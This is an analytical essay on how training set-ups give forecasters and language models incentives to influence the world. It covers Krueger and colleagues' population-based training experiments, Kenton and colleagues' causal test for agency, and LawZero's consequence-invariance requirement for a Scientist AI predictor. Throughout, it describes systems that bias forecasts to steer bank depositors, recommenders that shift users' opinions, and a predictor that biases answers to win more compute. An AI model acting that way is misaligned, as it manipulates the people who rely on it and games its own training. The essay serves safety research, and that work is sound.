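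Two of Perdomo and colleagues' assumptions fit language models poorly. First, they assume that the same model always leads to the same data, no matter when people use it, but readers remember what they read and old pages stay online. Second, they let the data depend on the model's weights, although readers see only its outputs. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) fixes the second problem by making the data depend on the model's prediction function.

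### Selection by an outer loop

Ordinary training leads to the stable forecast, but developers also run several models and keep the better ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the effect of this selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *pursued* if the learner does behave that way. A hidden incentive is present but not revealed.

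The test for supervised learning has no inputs. The learner predicts two random numbers, both centred on zero, so its best guess for each is 0. But if its guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other number will be exactly 0 on the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the squared error on the current step and removes the other number's variance from the error on the next. A learner that makes this trade fails the test.

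In a second test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next step, so constant cooperation scores 0 per step and constant defection scores −½. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner on its immediate reward alone, which favours defection. Cooperating therefore counts as failure, because it shows that the learner is exploiting an effect outside its objective.

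Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. The loss and reward stayed the same, but with large populations and short intervals the learners often failed. The inner training never rewarded a learner for its effects on later data, but the outer loop did, because learners that had improved their own future data scored better and were kept.

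The length of the interval does not explain every failure. Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared scores after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it starts from a better position. To separate the two explanations, they tried an outer loop that adds up reward over a whole interval, and this failed only when the interval was longer than one step. They also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with no outer loop. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only after they had fixed the starting state and planted one false memory of a defection that went badly. Without that preparation it always learned to defect. So correlation between successive actions can produce the behaviour on its own, though the evidence comes from a contrived case.

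A third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and unsatisfied users gradually left. Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and altered the mix of users more quickly. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user eventually. The extra shift appeared only among learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that weak learners could not exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues built the shift into the simulation, so the experiment is evidence about how selection acts on such a shift, but not about its size on real news sites.

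The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from its own changes. It brought results on both tests close to the baseline, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and single-step intervals. It did not work in the recommender.

Later work changes the score instead. In Hudson's example, a decision-maker asks a forecaster what would follow from each of two actions, then picks the one with the better forecast. One action gives a good outcome half the time, and the other a quarter of the time. Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecaster leads the decision-maker to the better action and has an expected score of −0.69. If the forecaster says the better action has only a one-in-five chance of a good outcome, the decision-maker takes the worse action. An honest forecast for that action has a higher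 expected score, −0.56, because its outcome is easier to predict. Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and subtract the average of the others' scores from each one's own. Steering towards predictable outcomes then raises all the original scores equally, so no forecaster benefits. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate, and the same training removed manipulation that models had already learned. Hudson also names economic competition as a possible outer loop, alongside population-based training, but the experiments don't test it.

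### Where the boundary belongs

These results suggest a rule for how much of the world and how much time a diagram should include. Training selects weights by comparing their scores. If it scores all the candidates on the same data, no candidate benefits from its own effects on the world, and the diagram should leave those effects out. If it scores each candidate in a world that the candidate has affected, the diagram should include that effect. Retraining falls under the first case even if it continues for years, while population-based training falls under the second even with an interval of one step, because each learner inherits the state it left behind.

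| Diagram | Path from output through the world to a score | Control incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on fixed text | none | none |
| Use with frozen weights | no score | nothing to evaluate |
| Reinforcement learning, frozen reward model, chat only | none through a person | none on raters, though the reward model may favour what misled them |
| Reinforcement learning with live raters or tools | answer → rater or files → reward | admitted |
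| Successive models, one at a time | none | none |
| Successive models chosen by later results | output → web text → later loss | admitted |

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines influence more broadly, basing incentives on the actual dynamics of the environment instead of the training set-up. This is useful for preventing harm, but a diagram with such wide boundaries is a poor guide to what a network has learned. A diagram of the whole economy would probably contain a path from any chatbot's answers to its maker's revenue and then to its successor's training, which would imply that every commercial program has an incentive to control nearly everything.

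The rule also implies that an outer loop alone is not enough. Developers of base models compare training recipes and keep the better ones, but if they judge them by loss on the same held-out text, no recipe gains from influencing that text. The path exists when they choose by something the models affect, such as how long users keep talking. Even then the pressure may be weak, because Krueger and colleagues needed large populations and frequent replacement, whereas a company releases only a few models a year.

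For the post-trained models in use in 2026, the pretraining verdict describes most of their training but is no longer enough to answer the question, because the final weights also come from a stage with paths through raters, tools or both. While people use such a model, its weights are frozen, and the test has nothing to evaluate unless one carries over a score from training. The natural choice is the post-training reward, with its paths. If the developers later train on users' ratings of those conversations, the conversations become part of training, and the users' approval lies on the path to the score. A web corpus collected in 2026 also contains text by earlier models, but ordinary pretraining on it produces the retrained forecaster, not the steering one.

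The stages are least distinct in what *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) calls self-evolving systems, in which the current model guides the generation and selection of data for its own later training. Errors in an early version affect the data for all later ones. If each update only fits the new data, such a system should move towards a stable point, if one exists. But if the developers keep an update because the system later scored better on data it produced, they are running the outer loop from Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

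## Testing for agency by changing what the outputs cause

All of these diagrams assume that the model's output is a decision and that its training score is a utility. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments that could establish whether a variable is a decision or a utility. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to block a pipe as well as a purpose-made plug, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

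This test avoids the problem that all behaviour maximises some utility function. You can write a utility function for a rock, but the rock's behaviour does not change when its consequences change. Kenton and colleagues compare their criterion with a 2018 proposal by Orseau and colleagues, which counts a system as an agent if a goal gives a short description of its behaviour. That proposal uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it may classify a rock as an agent. It also provides little evidence about a system that makes one choice between two options, because that behaviour already has a very short description.

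### Mechanism nodes

Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the causal graph. Each ordinary, or "object-level", variable gets a mechanism node, which specifies how that variable depends on the variables pointing at it. In the bank example, whether depositors run is an object-level variable, and its mechanism is the rule r(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. The mechanism of the forecast is the forecaster's policy. An arrow from the run's mechanism to the forecast's mechanism means that the forecaster would adopt a different policy if depositors reacted differently to the forecast.

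The two layers allow two kinds of experiment. An object-level intervention, such as bribing the depositors to stay at home one Monday, sets a variable on one occasion after the system has settled on a policy, so the system cannot adapt. A mechanism intervention changes the rule that determines the variable and lets the system respond. For example, the depositors might permanently change how they react, and the forecaster would keep learning until its forecasts stopped changing. The criterion for agency concerns mechanism interventions.

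### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the method with a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The object-level graph is choice → position → cheese.

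If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by moving as intended to cheese on the right or by slipping towards cheese on the left, with a total probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows how the best choice changes when an experimenter alters the ice or the placement of the cheese.

| Chance of slipping | Chance that cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
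|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that can learn about these changes will switch from right to left in the second and third rows. But if the chance of slipping rises only to 0.4, the mouse will still choose right, because that succeeds 58 per cent of the time. If a system doesn't respond to one intervention, that is therefore weak evidence that it is not an agent.

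Algorithm 1 builds the graph from experiments. For each ordered pair of variables, including the mechanisms, it holds everything else fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second ever changes. If it does, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. For the mouse, it finds the object-level arrows, an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and arrows from the mechanisms of position and cheese to the mouse's policy.

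The algorithm then marks some of the arrows between mechanisms as *terminal edges*. These are meant to identify what an agent values for its own sake. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after experimenters stop W from affecting anything downstream.
- V's mechanism no longer responds after experimenters stop V from affecting anything downstream.

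Experimenters make these cuts by intervening on mechanisms, so the system can adapt to them. In the example, getting the cheese has no downstream effects, so the arrow from its mechanism to the mouse's policy automatically meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because a mouse whose choice did not affect its position would have no reason to adapt to where the cheese was. The arrow from the position's mechanism fails the first condition, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if getting the cheese no longer depended on its position. The mouse's position therefore matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese.

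*Algorithm 2* turns the result into a diagram of agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. The algorithm labels the mouse's choice a decision, the cheese a utility and the position a chance node.

Testing for agency this way can take many experiments. In a comment on *Discovering Agents* (2022), a forum summary of the paper, its poster zac_kenton estimates that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. That estimate covers the number of pairs of variables, but Algorithm 1 may also have to test each pair under every combination of settings for the other variables. With 20 two-valued variables, it may have to test up to 262,144 combinations per pair.

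### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 in the paper states that the two algorithms recover the correct diagram if five assumptions hold:

- If we link each decision to those of the same agent's utilities that it can affect, each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, which no other agent shares.
- After any mechanism intervention, every agent chooses a policy that maximises its expected utility, given what the others do.
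- An agent that faces a tie between policies always breaks it in the same way.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
- Experimenters can make any variable follow any deterministic function of the variables pointing at it.

Kenton and colleagues show that the algorithms make errors without the first assumption. If a robot and a human share one utility, the algorithms merge them into a single agent. If an agent's choice affects its own utility only by changing what another agent does, the algorithms mislabel that choice as a chance node. Under weaker conditions, Algorithm 2 still finds the real decisions but may also label other variables as decisions.

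The second assumption is the hardest to accept for neural networks, since training rarely finds an optimal policy. The third matters for the steering forecaster because 0 and 1 tie exactly, and if it switched between them arbitrarily, an experimenter could mistake this for a response to an intervention. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024), from the journal version of the paper, adds that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

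### When the ordinary diagram misses an incentive

The extra layer can reveal a dependence that an ordinary causal influence diagram leaves out. Everitt and colleagues redesigned a content recommender so that its utility is the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user's opinions before seeing any recommendations, rather than the number of actual clicks. The recommended content affects the user's later opinions, but no path leads from those opinions to the utility. The ordinary diagram therefore admits no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, and Everitt and colleagues concluded that the system had no incentive to manipulate them.

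Kenton and colleagues consider a click predictor that its developers fitted to past data, in which angry posts made people angrier and more likely to click. The predictor will give angry posts high scores, so the recommender will show them. If angry posts had left people's opinions unchanged, the data would have contained fewer clicks on them, the predictor would have scored them lower, and the recommender would have chosen differently. The mechanised graph therefore has a path from the mechanism of users' later opinions, through the mechanism of predicted clicks, to the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on users.

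A predictor that does not reflect how recommendations change opinions would not create this path. The ordinary diagram is the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if no arrows enter the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

The actor-critic system poses a related problem. As before, the actor's utility is the critic's estimate of the reward for the actor's chosen action. The critic's utility is minus the squared difference between that estimate and the actual reward.

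When the critic's policy is held fixed, changing how actions affect the world does not change the actor's policy, because the critic's estimates stay the same. When the critic can adapt, its policy responds to the change, and the actor's policy responds to the critic's. The two algorithms correctly identify two agents with separate utilities. Kenton and colleagues credit Paul Christiano with pointing out that a diagram with the critic as the only decision-maker also looks reasonable, but it wrongly implies that the system does not try to influence the state or the reward. A coarser diagram without the critic, action → state → reward, has a control incentive on both the state and the reward.

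### Running the test on the bank

Nobody seems to have applied this test to forecasts of a bank run, but the definitions are enough to work out the result. The first case is an unpublished forecast. The system is the forecaster together with its training process, and the variables are the forecast, the run and the score.

If the historical rate of runs were 0.5 instead of 0.3, training would produce a forecast of 0.5. If the developers used the absolute error instead of the squared error, the expected penalty would be 0.3 + 0.4q, and training would produce a forecast of 0. So the forecaster's policy responds to the mechanisms of both the run and the score.

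Now suppose the developers award the same score regardless of the forecast and outcome. Changing the run rate would then not change the policy, so the arrow from the run's mechanism is not terminal. The arrow from the score's mechanism is terminal, because nothing lies downstream of the score and the policy stops responding to that mechanism when the forecast has no effect on the score. Algorithm 2 therefore labels the forecast a decision, the score a utility and the run a chance node. By this criterion, training counts as an agent whose utility is the negative of its loss.

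The forecaster's policy responded to the mechanism behind the bank run even though its forecast could not affect the depositors. This follows from the paper's result that, under the five assumptions, a policy depends on a variable's mechanism whenever knowing that mechanism could help to choose the best decision, whether or not the decision affects the variable. Kenton and colleagues propose adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence, but here it shows only that the forecaster learns about banks.

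Publishing the forecast adds the arrow from forecast to run. The next table gives each forecaster's published forecast before and after two changes to the depositors' mechanism. The first makes depositors less responsive, so that the run rate becomes 0.1 + 0.4q. The second freezes the run rate at the level the current forecast produces, so that depositors no longer react to the forecast. The static forecaster's weights stay fixed, while the procedures that produced the other two forecasters continue until their forecasts settle. The steering forecaster has two best options, and the table follows the one that publishes 0.

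| Forecaster | Original forecast | Depositors less responsive | Run rate frozen at its current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Steering | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The first change gives a misleading result. The retrained forecaster moves to the new fixed point, 0.1/(1 − 0.4), but the steering forecaster keeps forecasting 0, because its expected loss, now 0.1 + 0.2q + 0.2q², is still lowest there. Anyone who took a response to the depositors' mechanism as evidence of steering would therefore mistake the retrained forecaster for the steering one.

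The second change correctly distinguishes the two forecasters. The retrained forecaster is already performatively stable, so its forecast stays the same. The steering forecaster had an error of 0.1 because that error kept runs rare. Once depositors stop reacting, the error no longer affects runs, and the steering forecaster switches to the accurate forecast.

Freezing reveals steering only when steering benefits the forecaster. If depositors originally followed 0.4 + 0.2q, the retrained and steering forecasters would both publish 0.5, and neither would change its forecast after the freeze.

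The two algorithms do not make this distinction. The retrained and steering forecasters' policies both respond to the mechanisms of the run and the score, so Algorithm 2 gives both the same diagram, with a path from forecast through run to score. That is right for the steering forecaster, but for the retrained forecaster the path suggests an incentive that does not affect its training. Theorem 1 does not cover this case, because the retrained forecaster does not maximise its expected utility in that diagram. It publishes 0.5, with an expected penalty of 0.25, although publishing 0 would reduce the penalty to 0.10. Anyone experimenting on the finished system still needs to know which data its training uses to compare candidates.

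The results also depend on which variables the graph includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint, the thermometer that someone builds from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. When the graph includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the graph omits the blueprint, or the utility if it omits correctness instead.

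In the bank example, suppose the graph includes only the published forecast and the run. The forecaster still responds to the run rate after experimenters stop the forecast from affecting depositors. The arrow from the run's mechanism therefore fails the second condition for a terminal edge, and Algorithm 2 finds no agent. A system that only wanted to prevent runs would have no reason to respond to the run rate once its forecasts had no effect, so the algorithm would label the run as its utility. This gives "having a preference about the bank" a clear meaning, and none of the three forecasters has such a preference, though the steering forecaster can still affect the bank a great deal.

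### Thermostats and frozen networks

Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat connected to a heater. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

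Kenton and colleagues say that in reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally is not. A policy with frozen weights generally does not adapt when its actions begin to have different effects, but retraining in the changed environment would usually produce a different policy. They add that, for detecting goal-directed behaviour, the relevant system often includes the creation process.

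A language model in use also has frozen weights. If readers who used to follow its financial advice began to do the opposite, its function from text to probabilities would not change. No arrow therefore enters the policy's mechanism, and by this test the network alone is not an agent. Every frozen network gets this result, even a frozen copy of the steering forecaster, so the result is as uninformative as that of the control-incentive test.

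The test is more informative when it includes the training process, and its results differ by stage. In pretraining, the model's policy would change if journalists had written differently or if the developers had used another score. It would not change if readers reacted differently to the model, because the corpus already existed. Pretraining is therefore an agent by this definition, but it adapts to how people write and not to what the model's outputs cause. Repeated pretraining on new web text also adapts to readers' reactions, as the retrained forecaster does.

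If the raters stopped approving of confident mistakes, post-training would produce a chatbot with a different policy. This is true even with a frozen reward model, because the reward model was trained on the raters' judgements, as the recommender's predictor was trained on past clicks. The mechanised graph therefore shows that the policy depends on how people react to persuasive answers, a dependence the ordinary diagram omits.

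In the comments on zac_kenton's post, Ryan Carey doubts that one can apply the definition to a physical system, because the system's variables do not come sorted into mechanisms and object-level variables. He asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant decides to fight because it represents a desire to save its queen. He doubts that such questions have objectively right answers, and thinks the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than how to identify them.

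Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replies that repeated interactions give a natural way to sort the variables. He says that the reflex reflects a decision by evolution, just as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He would like a notion of a "proper agent" that adapts by itself instead of only inheriting agency from whatever made it. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but ants probably would not.

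MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, treat adaptation as a matter of degree and suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system responds. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow thicker fur over many generations. On this view, asking whether a language model is an agent requires specifying a timescale. Over several training runs, the process that produces the model clearly adapts. Within a single conversation, any adaptation has to come from the text the model reads.

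### Changing the prompt

Kenton and colleagues require that the system can learn about a changed mechanism. They note that this is easy with humans, because we can tell them. A prompt might seem to do the same for a language model. MacDermott and colleagues use Daniel Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They suggest that language models belong in the last and highest group, because they learn a great deal from humans in pretraining and people can teach them some things in the prompt.

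Suppose a prompt says that depositors now do the opposite of what the newspaper predicts, and the model changes its forecast. Whether this is adaptation depends on how we define the policy. If the policy is the whole function from text to probabilities, the prompt is one of its inputs, so the experimenter has changed what the model observes but not its policy. In the same way, an opponent's move changes what a chess program sees but not the program. If the policy is the way the model behaves for the rest of the conversation, the prompt helps to determine it, so a new prompt produces a new policy.

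Under either choice of variables the formalism permits, telling the model in a prompt that depositors have changed is not a mechanism intervention, because the depositors still behave as before. A proper experiment would change how they behave and give the model a way to detect the change. The difference is easy to test by changing the depositors without telling the model and by announcing a change that never happened. A model that sees only the announcement can respond only to that, whether it is true or false.

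Feeding the results back to the model comes closer to what the definition requires. Kenton and colleagues show how to derive a mechanised graph from a repeated game in which a player picks one of several options and receives a reward. The policy in each round depends on earlier choices and rewards, so collapsing the rounds into one produces an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the player's policy. A frozen language model could play such a game within a single conversation, with earlier results in its prompt. If experimenters changed the real rewards and the model's choices gradually followed, the model and its growing record would together satisfy the criterion, even though its weights had not changed.

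A forecaster that reads its own past results in this way could still be learning from them without steering outcomes. To check, an experimenter would again need to hold the run rate at its current level and see whether the forecast changed.

A base model is also hard to test this way, because the adaptation to changed consequences in its text may belong to a character and not to the model. Given a story in which a mouse learns that someone has moved the cheese, a good predictor will write that the mouse goes to the new place, because that is how such stories continue.

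Researchers disagree about what a model's responses to prompts can establish. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, refers sceptics to an interactive simulation in which language models respond to shifting legal incentives. It argues that people can best explain, predict and influence the most capable AI systems by treating them as agents that pursue goals. This standard is sensible for a court deciding whether a penalty would alter a deployed system's behaviour, but a system can meet it even if its goal does not come from the network.

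*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a stricter standard, defining agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. It argues that if a model behaves deceptively after a prompt gives it an objective, the result can be explained without the model having an objective of its own. Its authors know of no experiment that establishes a model's agency from deceptive behaviour. The same reasoning applies to described payoffs. If a prompt asks for the most profitable plan and the model's answer changes when the stated profits change, this shows only that the model can follow the request. Such a result is compatible with porby's claim that a base model has no unconditional preferences, because the preference for profit is conditional on the prompt.

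### Attempts on trained networks

No one appears to have published an attempt to run Algorithms 1 and 2 on a trained language model. When the paper came out, Everitt said in the discussion of zac_kenton's post that the work's main value lay in clarifying concepts and that the practicality of the algorithms was almost irrelevant.

Later research has developed parts of the approach. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that Everitt co-supervised, derives graphs of settled behaviour from a model of the learning process, which could help in deciding what counts as a mechanism. It works through two examples, a repeated choice between options with unknown rewards and an actor-critic system, and leaves experiments to future work. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that *Discovering Agents* requires someone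 to label the mechanisms by hand and gives only a yes-or-no result. They propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which gives a number.

The closest method that researchers have applied to language models comes from *The Reasons that Agents Act*. It tests whether an agent would still act the same way if some other action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth. The paper uses a behavioural version of this test to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models. That version agrees with the definition based on an agent's beliefs only if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. A language model may change its answer just because the prompt is worded differently,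 which would violate the second condition.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language-model agent by changing its environment in controlled ways, and also looks for information about the goal in the network's internal activations. The agent's behaviour was robust to changes that kept the task equally difficult, but varied with the difficulty of the task and with irrelevant cues that resembled goals. The paper also warns that consistent failure may come from a lack of ability rather than a lack of goals. The same caution applies to any intervention test of a trained network. If a forecaster did not change its forecasts when experimenters froze the run rate, it might have no interest in steering depositors, or it might have failed to notice that depositors had stopped reacting.

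## Checking that training ignores the consequences of predictions

Developers can avoid this ambiguity by inspecting how they trained the forecaster instead of experimenting on the finished model. In 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation in Montreal founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposed a criterion based on whether any part of training could reward a model for the consequences of its predictions.

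LawZero wants to build a system called Scientist AI around a model called the Predictor. Given a statement in ordinary language, the Predictor returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the Predictor outputs 0.05 for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A base model instead gives probabilities for the next word.

### The plain statement

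Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. By this definition, a classifier trained on the logarithmic score has no goal, but it would have one if its developers doubled the weight on one class.

The criterion is *consequence invariance*, which requires the trained model and every update to it to be the same whatever utility function someone chooses over the downstream effects of its predictions. For example, two developers who train a forecaster on the same data must get the same model, even if one wants a bank to survive and the other wants it to fail.

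Requiring training to ignore the consequences of predictions rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on the effects of a model's outputs. It also rules out training for anticipated future performance, even if the model never interacts with the world during training. Bengio explains in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that a predictor trained to reduce its errors after release could gain by biasing its predictions so that engineers give it more computing power.

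### What the requirement forbids and allows

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into two requirements. Requirement 3.36 covers the objective (the number that training reduces), the update rule (how training changes the weights) and the rule for choosing checkpoints (saved versions of the model). None of these may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or only desired.

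The requirement forbids developers to:

- reward the model for what happens after people read its answers
- choose the checkpoint that made the fewest errors once released
- penalise the model for outcomes that it predicts its own answers would cause, even harmful ones

It allows them to:

- train the model to predict consequences, including those of publishing its own forecast
- choose checkpoints by their performance on fixed data
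- add observed outcomes to the dataset for a later training run
- block dangerous answers with separate code that people can inspect

Training may penalize a forecaster for misjudging how depositors would react to a forecast of 0.9, but not because the depositors reacted badly.

Outcomes may be added to a later dataset, so the retrained forecaster is allowed as long as each round of training treats its data as fixed. Requirement 3.36 forbids the steering forecaster and the population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. It is less clear whether the requirement forbids a company from choosing between whole training recipes by how well the resulting products sell. Its wording covers a single training process, but Bengio and colleagues say in their introduction that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future predictors either.

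### The formal version

Requirement 5.4 tries to express the same idea as a symmetry. It uses the following terms:

- Ω is the set of possible worlds, each a complete assignment of values to everything the model covers.
- P₀, the prior, gives the probability of any event before the predictor sees data.
- Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records.
- Pₙ, the posterior, is the prior updated on Dₙ, which gives the probabilities an ideal reasoner would hold after seeing the data.
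- Q is the predictor, and Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to statement y in context x.
- J is the training objective, which is zero only when Q equals Pₙ.
- ν is the training process, and ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}) is the probability that one step turns predictor Q_{t−1} into Q_t.

A *consequence shuffle*, σ, is a one-to-one relabelling of the worlds in Ω that sends each world to one with the same past and leaves the prior probability of every event unchanged. The past includes the dataset, whatever could have caused it, and the causal laws, but published forecasts belong to the future. For example, if someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, one shuffle swaps heads and tails, along with everything that follows from them.

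Shuffling a statement y gives a statement σy about the relabelled worlds, so "heads" becomes "tails". Shuffling a predictor gives σQ, which answers the question (x, y) with Q(σy | σx). Writing C for the set of all shuffles, Bengio and colleagues define three kinds of invariance, each of which must hold for every σ in C:

- a predictor is invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every question it can answer
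- an objective is invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ)
- a training process is invariant if ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

Requirement 5.4 applies to the objective and the training process but not to the predictor, because a partly trained model will make lopsided errors by accident.

Proposition 5.3 states that the posterior Pₙ is itself invariant. The proof is short. A shuffle leaves the past alone, so σDₙ = Dₙ, and

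Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy, σx, σDₙ) / P₀(σx, σDₙ) = P₀(y, x, Dₙ) / P₀(x, Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x).

The middle step holds because shuffles preserve the prior. The training target therefore does not distinguish between futures that are equally likely under the prior and equally supported by the past. If some futures are more likely under the prior, they can also be more likely under the posterior.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast sets the chance of an upward step, within limits, so a predictor could push the number towards a target. Swapping up and down is a shuffle, so an invariant predictor that pushes the number down at 3 must push it up equally hard at −3. It cannot steer towards 5 from every starting point, because it would have to push up at both 3 and −3. It can steer towards 0, which the swap leaves unchanged.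 Invariance therefore protects only against steering towards targets that some shuffle moves.

### The symmetry test on the bank

The bank's response to a published forecast, r(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q, has a similar symmetry. Swapping "run" with "no run" and q with 1 − q leaves this law unchanged, because 1 − r(q) = 0.9 − 0.8q = r(1 − q). If the law is known and every forecast is equally likely under the prior, the swap is a consequence shuffle, so an invariant predictor must give a run probability 0.5.

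| Forecaster | Published forecast | Finished model unchanged by the swap | Training rewards effects of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.3 | no | no |
| Retrained | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Steering | 0 or 1 | no | yes |

The static forecaster fails when judged as a finished model, but only because its forecast is out of date. Nothing in its training rewarded it for affecting depositors, which is a good reason to judge the training process instead.

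The steering forecaster shows a weakness in Requirement 5.4. Its objective is the loss L(q) = 0.1 + 0.6q(1 − q), which is the same for q and 1 − q, so swapping the two doesn't detect the problem. Another shuffle might, but Bengio and colleagues' argument that rewarding consequences breaks the symmetry concerns an objective that prefers one of two equally likely outcomes, which this objective does not do. Requirement 3.36 clearly forbids the steering forecaster, so it is the safer test here. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the two requirements to future work.

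Requirement 5.4 is also very strict, and probably no ordinary network meets it exactly. A neural network learns some statements faster than others because of how people word them, so an update to a shuffled predictor will rarely match the shuffled version of the original update. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and hard to certify from a model's behaviour, and say they may eventually want to relax it.

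### The bound on dangerous predictors

A training process that never rewards consequences could still produce a dangerous model by accident. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that neither a randomly initialised network nor the ideal end point of training has coherent goals. Theorem 5.26 in the July paper is about the networks that arise between the two.

The developers first name a harmful event, H. Before releasing an answer, code called the *guardrail* queries the Predictor to find how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of H compared with withholding it. (The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent adds about 0.69.) If the increase reaches a set threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer.

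A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H over the whole deployment by more than a limit, A_safe. The theorem measures this rise with the posterior Pₙ, so it does not count hazards that the data give no reason to expect.

Next, group all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Within each band, some share of randomly initialised predictors is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these shares. C_bad is a limit on how far training can enrich them: at every step and in every band, the dangerous share is at most C_bad times what it was at initialisation. The theorem states that, at any training step,

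probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

For example, suppose there are two bands, with initial dangerous shares of 1 and 4 in a million, and training can multiply either share by at most 50. If training ends in the lower-risk band 10 per cent of the time, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 200 = 185 in a million. The theorem's simpler bound is 50 × 4 = 200 in a million, which holds because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The proof for any number of bands is the same.

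The calculation is proved, but there is no proof that the two factors are small. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were a million, the bound would be 1, which would rule nothing out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

The proof does not use consequence-invariance. It is the stated reason for expecting C_bad to be small. If no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, training should concentrate on them only through accidental correlations with things it does respond to, such as accuracy. This is plausible, but it is an argument about how neural networks learn and would need experimental support.

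They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical turns of conversation each. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error in the dangerous direction, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. In his talk, Bengio makes a similar point about the board game Go, where the probability of choosing the right move by chance 100 times in a row is 10^−200 if the chance is 1 in 100 each time.

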